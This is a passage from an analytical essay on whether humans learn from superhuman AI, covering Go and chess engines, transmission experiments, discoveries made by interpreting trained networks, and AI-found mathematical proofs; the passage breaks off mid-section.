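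The timing can't really show whether players copied moves or learned the reasons for them, because Leela Zero gave them more of both. AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. With Leela Zero, players could ask about any position, including one where they had gone wrong the day before, and get an answer at once. Even if it had shown only the best move, with no percentages or continuations, it would have given them far more to copy than 50 games.

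Shin, Kim and Kim say that this kind of software reveals the AI's "reasoning processes", while Choi and colleagues say that AI does not explain. Both are partly right. A continuation shows what is likely to follow a move, which can be enough for a professional to see why the move works. But neither a continuation nor a win probability is a principle that the player could apply in other positions. In a 2019 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo said that he studied the program's suggested moves and that understanding its win probabilities was his new way of learning.

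In their later paper, Choi and colleagues argue that it takes great skill to learn from the programs without explanations, because the best players changed most. By 2021 the ten most popular corner patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. But they had found in their earlier paper that the moves of less skilled professionals improved more. If understanding the programs were the main obstacle, weaker players should have gained least. Top players may have changed most because, with nobody better to learn from, they prepare their openings more thoroughly.

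### How new the openings were

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, looking mostly at each side's first move. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to what it was before AlphaGo. The change was much greater in the early 20th century, when players abandoned openings that had been common for hundreds of years and tried many new ones.

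The main families of openings that professionals use today were established before AlphaGo. Later programs, which learned without any human games, arrived at much the same ones. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016, though players of the feudal era would have found it "totally alien".

A measure based on two moves is coarse, since a game lasts about 200. The corner patterns could change completely without affecting that measure, and Choi and colleagues report that many of them did. The two studies suggest that the programs confirmed the outline of what professionals already knew and corrected the details. The corrections may have been easier to learn because players could fit them into openings they understood.

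### Chess

Chess players had strong computers much earlier, and the newest programs seem to have made less difference to them. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves from the games of each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors between 1985 and 2021. Stockfish 16 is about 700 Elo points stronger than the best human player.

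The top players improved gradually over the whole period. Their accuracy correlated with the strength of the best available engine (0.75), but any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when home computers had become powerful and the internet was spreading. They gained access to strong engines, large collections of games and distant opponents at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to engines alone.

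Bilalić and colleagues found no clear effect of the neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said it had changed his style. He went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but his measured quality of play in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below his level in the early 2010s.

Chess may differ from Go partly because chess players had already learned much of what engines could teach them. Chess engines were stronger than any person by the mid-2000s, and the new ones were only slightly stronger. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo had an Elo rating of about 2,000, while the best people were at nearly 4,000, and within a few years programs had passed 5,000. The study may also have missed some of what chess players learned, because it left out the first ten moves of every game as well-known theory, and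 in Go the gains were concentrated in the opening.

Chess computers helped players even when the machines still played worse than the best humans. A 2023 study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka compared players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who had no access until 1989. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the study, the computers helped weaker players who had few chances to train. They served as practice partners, not as sources of new ideas. Some of the improvement in Go may likewise come from having a strong opponent available at any hour, which would have helped players even if the program's play had contained no new ideas.

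### A strategy that people rarely find

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that controlled what its 1,155 participants saw. The Go and chess records lack this control.

Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each move gained or lost them a number of points. They could see only the moves available from where they stood. Someone who avoided losses could earn at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. Moves worth 400 points lay beyond at least three losses of 50, so the most anyone could score was

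$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2650.$$

People dislike taking losses, so the researchers expected few of them to find this strategy. A small neural network found it by trial and error after practising on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, whereas people had five minutes to work on six.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which. They watched the chosen player's moves on a network, repeated them, and then tried the same network themselves. After doing this for four networks, they solved four new ones, and the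 next generation could watch their moves on these. No participant saw the same network in more than one round, so they had to learn a strategy and not just a path.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and nine of those populations kept it through the last generation. Even in that generation, four steps removed from the machines, people in the 15 populations scored about 229 points more than those in the human-only ones.

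When the researchers asked participants to describe their approach, about 30 to 50% of each later generation in the machine-seeded populations wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. Almost nobody in the human-only populations wrote this, except in the one where a person had found the strategy. Participants never saw each other's descriptions, so they had worked out the idea by watching moves, without an explanation.

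Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can easily see its advantage. The researchers chose a task that met all three conditions. In pilot tests, people found some strategies without help, while others required long, exact sequences of moves that people couldn't pass on. The experiment therefore shows that such transmission is possible, but not how many machine discoveries are simple enough for it. The strategy of accepting some losses early can be stated in one sentence, but no one has done that for most of AlphaZero's concepts.

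The earlier experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, from 2022, was less encouraging. Its 177 participants also moved through networks of gains and losses, and again a machine accepted losses that people tended to avoid. On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person directly after the machine scored 31 points more than the person in the same position in a human-only chain. The next person's advantage was 13 points, which could have been chance, and people later in the chain had no advantage.

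| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | One, second in a chain of eight players | Three of the eight players in the first generation |
| Machine's skill | Tuned to match an average person | Far better than people |
| Whom people watched | The previous player | A player they chose after seeing scores |
| Practice | One replay of each network, then one attempt | Watching, repeating and retrying four networks |
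| Machine's influence | Gone after about two generations | Lasted to the end in 9 of 15 populations |

In the 2022 experiment, people copied fewer moves from the machine than from people with equally good scores, although they didn't know which moves were the machine's. The researchers think the visible losses discouraged them. Participants also had little chance to notice a general strategy, because the machine had produced only about one in 15 of the solutions that could have guided them. In the 2026 experiment, participants could compare scores, and 87% chose the highest-scoring player available. The advantage was probably easier to see than in 2022, as the third condition requires, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

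### Demonstration as the control

Neither experiment had a group that received the strategy in words. A single written sentence might have preserved it in the six populations that lost it, or might have made no difference to people who could already watch a good player. The Go records don't settle this either, because players got moves, win rates and continuations from the same tools.

Researchers would have to compare explanation with demonstration to find out what explanation adds. One group of Go players could study a program's moves in a set of positions, a second could see the same moves with win rates and continuations, and a third could also get a description of the idea behind the moves. All three groups would need equal time and practice, and would then play new positions without the program. A different program should grade their moves, and researchers could use games against players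 from outside the study to check whether better grades meant better results.

The choice of control group could change the conclusion. In the 2026 experiment, watching and copying alone raised the share of people who could state the strategy from almost none to between 30 and 50%. If the researchers had added a written explanation and compared the people who received it only with the human-only populations, they would have credited the explanation with all of this increase. The grandmaster study has a similar problem, because no one saw AlphaZero's moves without its lines of play.

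## Scientific case reports: discoveries made by examining a trained model

Go players could learn from a program by copying its moves, but a network that labels photographs gives only the labels. To learn from one, scientists have to find out what it responds to. This is microscope AI on a small scale, and the procedure is much the same in every field. Scientists take a network that predicts something experts can't and use explanations to guess what it relies on. They then turn the guess into a hypothesis about the world and test it on new data.

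Without the test, scientists could easily miss a mistake. An explanation may describe the network badly, the scientists may misread the explanation, or the network may rely on a quirk of its data. But a hypothesis that passes the test is probably true even if it came from a misreading.

### Men's and women's retinas

Ophthalmologists have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could do this from photographs with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, and guessing gives 0.5. Doctors don't need this prediction, but medical records nearly always include the patient's sex, which makes it a convenient test case.

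Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, investigated what such a network relies on. They trained their own on 3,306 photographs, compared with Poplin and colleagues' 1.8 million. It reached an AUC of 0.73 on test photographs from one source and 0.66 on those from another. Its heatmaps mostly covered the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also used a program to alter photographs to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. Photographs altered to raise the "male" score gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

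The researchers took two general ideas from these pictures, that the vessels and the optic disc are more prominent in men, and derived 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine of these passed a test on 100 new photographs. Five of the nine passed again on another 400, after a correction for the number of tests. In men, the vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper temple-side quarter of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was also darker.

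The table gives the size of these differences in standard deviations, along with one that failed the second test.

| Difference between men and women | First test (100 photographs) | Second test (400 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Number of junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Vessel coverage, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darkness of the ring | 0.35 | 0.24 |
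| Area of the optic disc (failed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

Every difference shrank, most of them by two thirds or more. Small first tests tend to exaggerate differences, because the ones that pass are mainly those that chance has inflated. The five findings also overlap, since branches, junctions and length all measure how extensive the vessels are. The p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the researchers had named the direction in advance, but only three of the five findings would have passed two-sided tests.

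Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Participants looked at 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's. They then had about 15 minutes of training, consisting of a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and judged 100 pairs again without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the other group's from 52.0% to 66.2%. Both groups began at chance and finished with about the same accuracy, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. The researchers compare this with an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which novices matched professionals after being told which feature to look for.

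The AUC measures how often the network would pick the man's photograph from a pair, so we can compare people with the network directly. Their 66% equals the network's score on one set of test photographs and is below its 73% on the other. Delavari and colleagues say this is consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But equal scores don't show that people used the same features. No group practised without first seeing the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from the 50 practice pairs. Neither group's average was clearly above the network's score, and networks trained on far more photographs do much better.

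### The dispute over earlier results

Yamashita and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that people could tell the sexes apart by certain features of these photographs. They measured about 40 features, including the angles between vessels and the colour around the optic disc, and a statistical formula that combined the best ones scored about 0.78. Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's team tested all these features on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. With 40 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would look significant by chance. Delavari and colleagues add that the features were chosen from clinical knowledge, so the results don't show what a network relies on.

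Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, replied to Yamashita and colleagues with their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time. They covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. This led them to the vessels near the optic disc, and they confirmed that the angles between these vessels differ by sex. They did not find the colour difference, probably because they had evened out the colours before training.

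The researchers also ruled out one explanation of how the network identifies women's retinas. Women's cells each switch off one of their two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a visible pattern in the retina. The researchers gave the network 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and so would lack this pattern. It classified 33 as female, so it can't have depended on the pattern.

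Dieck and colleagues then taught the vessel angles to website visitors, who practised on 50 photographs with feedback and took a test on 50 more. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%. They judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing from a pair. Under the standard model of such judgements, the 66% in Delavari and colleagues' study corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which is better than 54% but far below 82.9%.

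So people have recovered only a small part of what the better networks extract. The results in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) suggest that some of the rest may be in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. On photographs from another hospital, the network identified sex correctly for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, but only 69.4% of those with foveal disease. Dieck and colleagues had looked for a structural difference between the sexes in that area and found none.

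*Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a review, notes that several other studies of retinal photographs did not formally check whether the regions their networks highlighted contained meaningful damage to the small blood vessels.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians can replace the test on fresh data with a proof. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., 2021) reports a study of knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. One, the signature, comes from algebra, while others, such as a volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. Its predictions were much better than chance, which suggested a connection that nobody had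 described.

They then calculated how strongly the network's output responded to each input, and three inputs stood out. The mathematicians on the team combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it is always close to twice the signature, with a gap limited by the volume. That turned out to be false for some specially constructed knots. They added a correction and proved that, for some constant $c$ and every knot of the type called hyperbolic,

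$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3},$$

where $\mathrm{inj}(K)$ measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes.

The mathematicians ended up with more than the network had, since its predictions were only usually right. But the explanation gave them only a list of three inputs, and they supplied the definition of the slope, the correction and the proof themselves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough to find the connection.

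### What judges respond to in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, examined a network that predicted whether an American judge would jail a defendant before trial. The defendant's police photograph alone helped it predict the decision, even after the researchers allowed for features that psychologists had already studied. To find out why, they generated pairs of artificial faces that were alike except for changes that raised or lowered the network's prediction. People who looked at the pairs named the differences, which included how well-groomed the face looked and how full or heavy it was. Other people then rated real photographs for these features, and the researchers found that judges had jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often.

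The network learned to reproduce the judges' decisions, so its task was emulation. Explanations of such a model normally teach nothing new to the people it copies. These explanations could teach the judges something about how they decide, because people can make a decision without knowing everything that influenced it. They could not teach the judges which defendants are dangerous.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

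The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier that uses Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. In 2026, Prima Mente and the company Goodfire reported what the classifier relies on, in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

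The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into separate features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation, one of the chemical marks. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful for a simple classifier.

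They trained this classifier on 81 people and tested it on 25 from another study. It reached an AUC of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. Similar classifiers reached 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using the fragments' cell types, and one that combined all three kinds of information reached 0.84. With only 25 people in the test, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Goodfire acknowledges this, and also that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

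Goodfire gives no score for the full model on those 25 people, so the simple classifier can't be compared with the model it came from. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with 89% success, but on a different test. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That seems premature, because cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection. The idea was available, and interpretability provided a reason to try it first. Goodfire's more modest description, "hypothesis triage", fits the evidence better.

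### Formulas extracted from networks

Physicists have turned parts of a network into a formula that sometimes predicts new data better than the network does. They use symbolic regression, in which a program combines variables, numbers and operations into many candidate formulas, then repeatedly keeps and varies the ones that fit best. It then picks a formula that gains a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity.

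This search is infeasible on raw data with many interacting objects. Suppose the answer is one unknown function applied to a sum of another function's outputs, and each function could be any of a billion formulas. A program that searches for both at once has to consider $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ combinations. If a network first learns the two functions in separate parts, the program can fit a formula to each part and has to consider only two billion formulas.

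Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) built networks with such parts in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. One part computes a "message" for each pair of objects, the network adds up the messages that reach each object, and another part turns the sum into a prediction. Newtonian physics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages. The researchers also penalised large messages so that the network would use as few numbers as possible. On simulated particles under an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the true forces accounted for 99% of the variation in the messages with the penalty and 0.4% without it.

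They then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists would like to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from the halos nearby. From a network trained on a simulated universe with 215,854 halos, the researchers extracted this formula for the excess density $\delta_i$ at halo $i$:

$$\hat\delta_i = k_1 + \frac{S_i}{k_2 + k_3 M_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{M_j + k_4}{(k_5\,r_{ij})^{k_6} + k_7}$$

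$M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$, and $k_1$ to $k_7$ are constants. The sum gives the most weight to heavy, close neighbours. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula like those scientists had designed by hand.

To see how well the formula extends to new conditions, the researchers repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and got a formula of the same form. They then tested this formula and the network on the halos they had left out.

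| Average error | Halos used for training | Denser halos, left out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the familiar halos, but its error more than doubled on the denser ones, while the formula's hardly changed. Cranmer and colleagues point out that a common type of network extends its predictions beyond the training data in straight lines. For example, such a network might learn a force of $1/r^2$ perfectly at distances from 1 to 10. The force falls from about 0.0123 at distance 9 to 0.0100 at distance 10. If the network continues that line to distance 20, it predicts about −0.013, which turns attraction into repulsion. Anyone who has the formula can calculate the correct value, 0.0025.

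Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to real observations. They trained a network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, without giving it their masses. Its predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. Symbolic regression then tried more than a hundred million formulas for the force, and the best was Newton's law of gravitation. Orbits calculated with this formula stayed closer to the observations than the network's did. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, their average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

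In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a set of equations with chaotic behaviour. The network predicted that path better than formulas extracted from it, but the formulas had a much lower average error on 200 paths from other starting points. The formulas did not exactly match the true equations.

Other extracted formulas have only matched their network. In *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) used 1.4 billion buoy measurements to study rogue waves, which are more than twice as high as the surrounding sea would suggest. Their formula was as accurate as the network and predicted rogue waves better than current theory. *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_{\rm m}$ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) describes a formula for how much matter a simulated universe contains,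 which was about as accurate as the network it came from. Formulas can also do worse than the network. When Tan and colleagues replaced some layers of a language model with formulas, the model ran 2–19% faster but became worse at predicting text. Simple formulas presumably help most where the subject follows a simple law.

### How much the researchers put in

Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network that they used to recover gravity from data, along with the assumption that physics works the same in every direction. They say the discovery was only possible because of such choices. Häfner and colleagues started with a diagram of the known causes of rogue waves and gave their networks only the quantities in it. They trained 24 networks and chose a simpler one because the more complex networks predicted better but were less consistent across different seas.

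A network without this kind of help can predict well and still contain no law worth extracting. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' positions accurately even in solar systems it had never encountered. The researchers then trained it a little further on the forces at some points and had it predict the forces at the rest. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics, but the transformer did badly. Symbolic regression on its predicted forces produced a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

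*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. When given a long series of past positions, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When limited to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does.

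Both networks can predict orbits, but people would extract a different law from each. Liu and colleagues knew which limit to try because, under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. They also knew what the right answer looked like. In a field where the correct law is unknown, nobody could tell that an extracted law was nonsense just by reading it. They could find out only by testing its predictions on new data.

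### Whether people surpassed the network

A person with an ordinary computer can use Cranmer and colleagues' formula to predict the densest halos better than the network can, and no longer needs the network. This is a stronger result than any in the chess study, where players could at best match AlphaZero's moves.

This result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, because the formula includes information from outside the network. The researchers fitted the formula's constants to the true densities, not to the network's answers. Their preference for simple formulas also counts as task knowledge.

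The networks that the formulas beat were also fairly weak. Lemos and colleagues describe theirs as relatively simple and expect newer ones to be more accurate. People can also put a formula back into the network, as Tan and colleagues did with the Lorenz system. After some further training, this hybrid also beat the original network on new paths. People with the formula had outdone the original network but not the hybrid.

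It is less clear how much anyone understood the dark-matter formula. A program found it, and Cranmer and colleagues could explain only part of it. They expected closer neighbours to count more, but left some of its other features for a later study to explain. A physicist can use such a formula without knowing why it works, much as a doctor can use a network's diagnosis, although a formula is far easier to study than a network.

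### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks far better than people can. Brinkmann and colleagues cite it as a superhuman model whose discoveries, unlike those of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, have not become new human intuitions. Biologists have learned the likely shapes of a great many proteins from it, but this new knowledge came from the model's predictions. Knowing one protein's shape doesn't let a biologist work out the next one, and a finished shape doesn't show how the protein folded into it.

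One possible reason is that no short rule connects sequence to shape. The physicists' formulas came from subjects where a few variables and a simple law were enough, but folding may depend on too many small interactions for that. Brinkmann and colleagues even call AlphaFold's discovery unlearnable, though they say so in passing and did not test it. That people have not yet learned a rule is weak evidence that they can't.

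### Failures and the human share

Published cases are a poor guide to how often this kind of research works, because a team that examines a network and finds nothing has little to publish. If a hundred teams each took one false hypothesis from a network and tested it at the usual 5% level, about five would get a positive result by chance and could report it as a discovery. Delavari and colleagues are unusually informative because they listed all 14 of their hypotheses, including the nine that failed, but nobody has a similar list for the whole field.

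Even in a successful case, it is hard to tell how much the network contributed. The vessels and the optic disc are the most conspicuous features in a photograph of a retina, so a researcher looking for sex differences might have measured them without a heatmap, as Yamashita and colleagues did.

To confirm that their network had learned something, Delavari and colleagues trained another on the same photographs with the labels "male" and "female" shuffled at random, and it scored no better than chance. They did not draw hypotheses from the second network's heatmaps, but they could have asked researchers who didn't know which network was which to draw 14 hypotheses from each. If both sets had passed the tests equally often, the ideas would have come from the researchers.

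## Mathematical case reports: what people learn from proofs found by AI

In the knot study, people used a network to find a connection and then wrote the proof themselves. AI systems now write whole proofs, including proofs of statements that had been open for decades. A proof explains why a statement is true, not how the model found the proof, and a student can learn the mathematics without knowing how the model found it. But a correct proof can leave readers with no idea why anyone would have thought of it, and they may need to know that to solve the next problem.

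### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, and they skip steps that look obvious. A proof checker is a program that checks every step. The best known, Lean, requires every definition and inference to be explicit and checks each one mechanically, as Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* explains.

Slides by de Moura, who created Lean, show how much detail a Lean proof needs. An AI tool proved in Lean that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ and adds 1. Any prime that divides the result must be larger than $n$. To write this in Lean, the AI first had to define the product and prove that it is greater than zero, which a textbook would leave out.

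Anyone can rerun the check without AI, and they don't have to trust the author or understand the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard would ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Programs can largely answer the last three, but the first needs a person who knows the subject, because Lean would accept a proof even if someone had defined a key term in a way that made the theorem trivial.

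Someone who relies on a Lean check learns that a statement is true, but not why. What else people learned varied greatly across four results from 2026.

### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Grids can give many such pairs. On a grid of whole-number points, each point far enough from the edge has only 4 others at distance 1 but 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes those distances 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, and Erdős used this to get at least $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above some fixed number greater than 1.

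In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do. The points of a grid correspond to numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, and the model replaced these with numbers from more elaborate systems. Erdős had used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then wrote their own version of the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, they call it "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". The model had used many primes at once and had to balance their number against the size of the number system. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime is enough. With the prime 101, their construction gives an exponent of about $1 + 6.24 \times 10^{-38}$, which is useless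 in practice but refutes the conjecture. The argument is a few pages long and requires about a year of graduate number theory. Another paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), is about the size of the improvement.

Sawin also explained why people had missed the idea. The natural first step is to replace the grid with a single larger number system, but any such system gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. He then considered two related problems, the number of different distances among $n$ points and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to using the method on either.

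Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no new geometric tools. Most of the ingredients were already in the literature, so in the chess study's terms, people had nearly all the pieces but had not put them together.

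Timothy Gowers suggested judging how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His first hint for this proof is "Look for a counterexample", which is only one bit of information but is valuable because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. His second is to generalise the best known construction. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the experts who spent time on the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent that time looking for one. If so, telling the right people only that the conjecture was false would have been almost as useful as giving them the proof.

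Jacob Tsimerman, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had limited himself to systems of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "very scary" because so many choices have to work together. In effect, he already had Gowers's first two hints and still needed a third.

The nine also had the model's chain of thought, which is evidence of how it found the proof. Arul Shankar noticed that the model spent most of it trying to construct a counterexample. The chain of thought didn't fully explain why the model built its number systems in steps of three, when steps of two are slightly simpler. The only clue was a line about "nuisances" in the simpler case.

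### The Jacobian conjecture

A map can turn three complex numbers into three others using only polynomials. The Jacobian conjecture held that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. In calculus, the test for the first property is whether a certain determinant, the Jacobian, is a nonzero constant.

On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that breaks the rule, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it the same day with Isabelle, another proof checker. With $u = 1 + z_1z_2$, the map is

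$$F = \big(u^3z_3 + z_2^2u(1+3u),\;\; z_2 + 3z_1u^2z_3 + 3z_1z_2^2(1+3u),\;\; 2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3\big).$$

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At the second point, for example, $u = -\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate of the image is $-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$.

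A student could verify all this in an afternoon without learning why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed this problem on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, but for the Jacobian to be constant, 1,299 of its coefficients might have to be zero at once. So the formula on its own looked to Tao like "a massive miracle".

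Other people had already found a geometric reason for it, and Tao rewrote this with as little advanced geometry as he could. His version starts from the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic. This map sends three different pairs to the cubic $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$, because any of the three factors can be the linear polynomial. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so if the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, one can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, even though some pairs that are further apart have the same product, and a counterexample needs both properties.

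The remaining problem is the number of dimensions. A linear polynomial $az + bw$ and a quadratic $cz^2 + dzw + ew^2$ have five coefficients between them, and a counterexample in three dimensions can have only three. Tao imposes two conditions:

$$a^2e - abd + cb^2 = 1, \qquad ad + bc = 1.$$

The first ensures that the two polynomials share no root and rules out trivial variations such as doubling one and halving the other. The second fixes one coefficient of the cubic. This leaves a curved three-dimensional space, and the counterexample works only if polynomial changes of variable can flatten it into an ordinary one. Tao verified by calculation that they can, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

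He had still replaced a coincidence among 1,299 coefficients with a much smaller one. His construction recovers the original map, up to simple changes of variable. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explained less in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They used some simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

The formula doesn't show whether Fable used polynomial multiplication to find it, but the explanation is correct either way. Tao didn't use the explanation to prove anything new, and the two-dimensional case was still open when he wrote.

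### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random data, and they reduced the question to one about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example, in which each $x_i$ is 0 or 1:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

The influence of a bit is the change in $f$ when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping $x_4$ always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes $f$ by 0.2, but only when $x_2 = 1$, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that if a polynomial of degree $d$ stays between 0 and 1 and its values have variance $v$, then some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however many bits there are.

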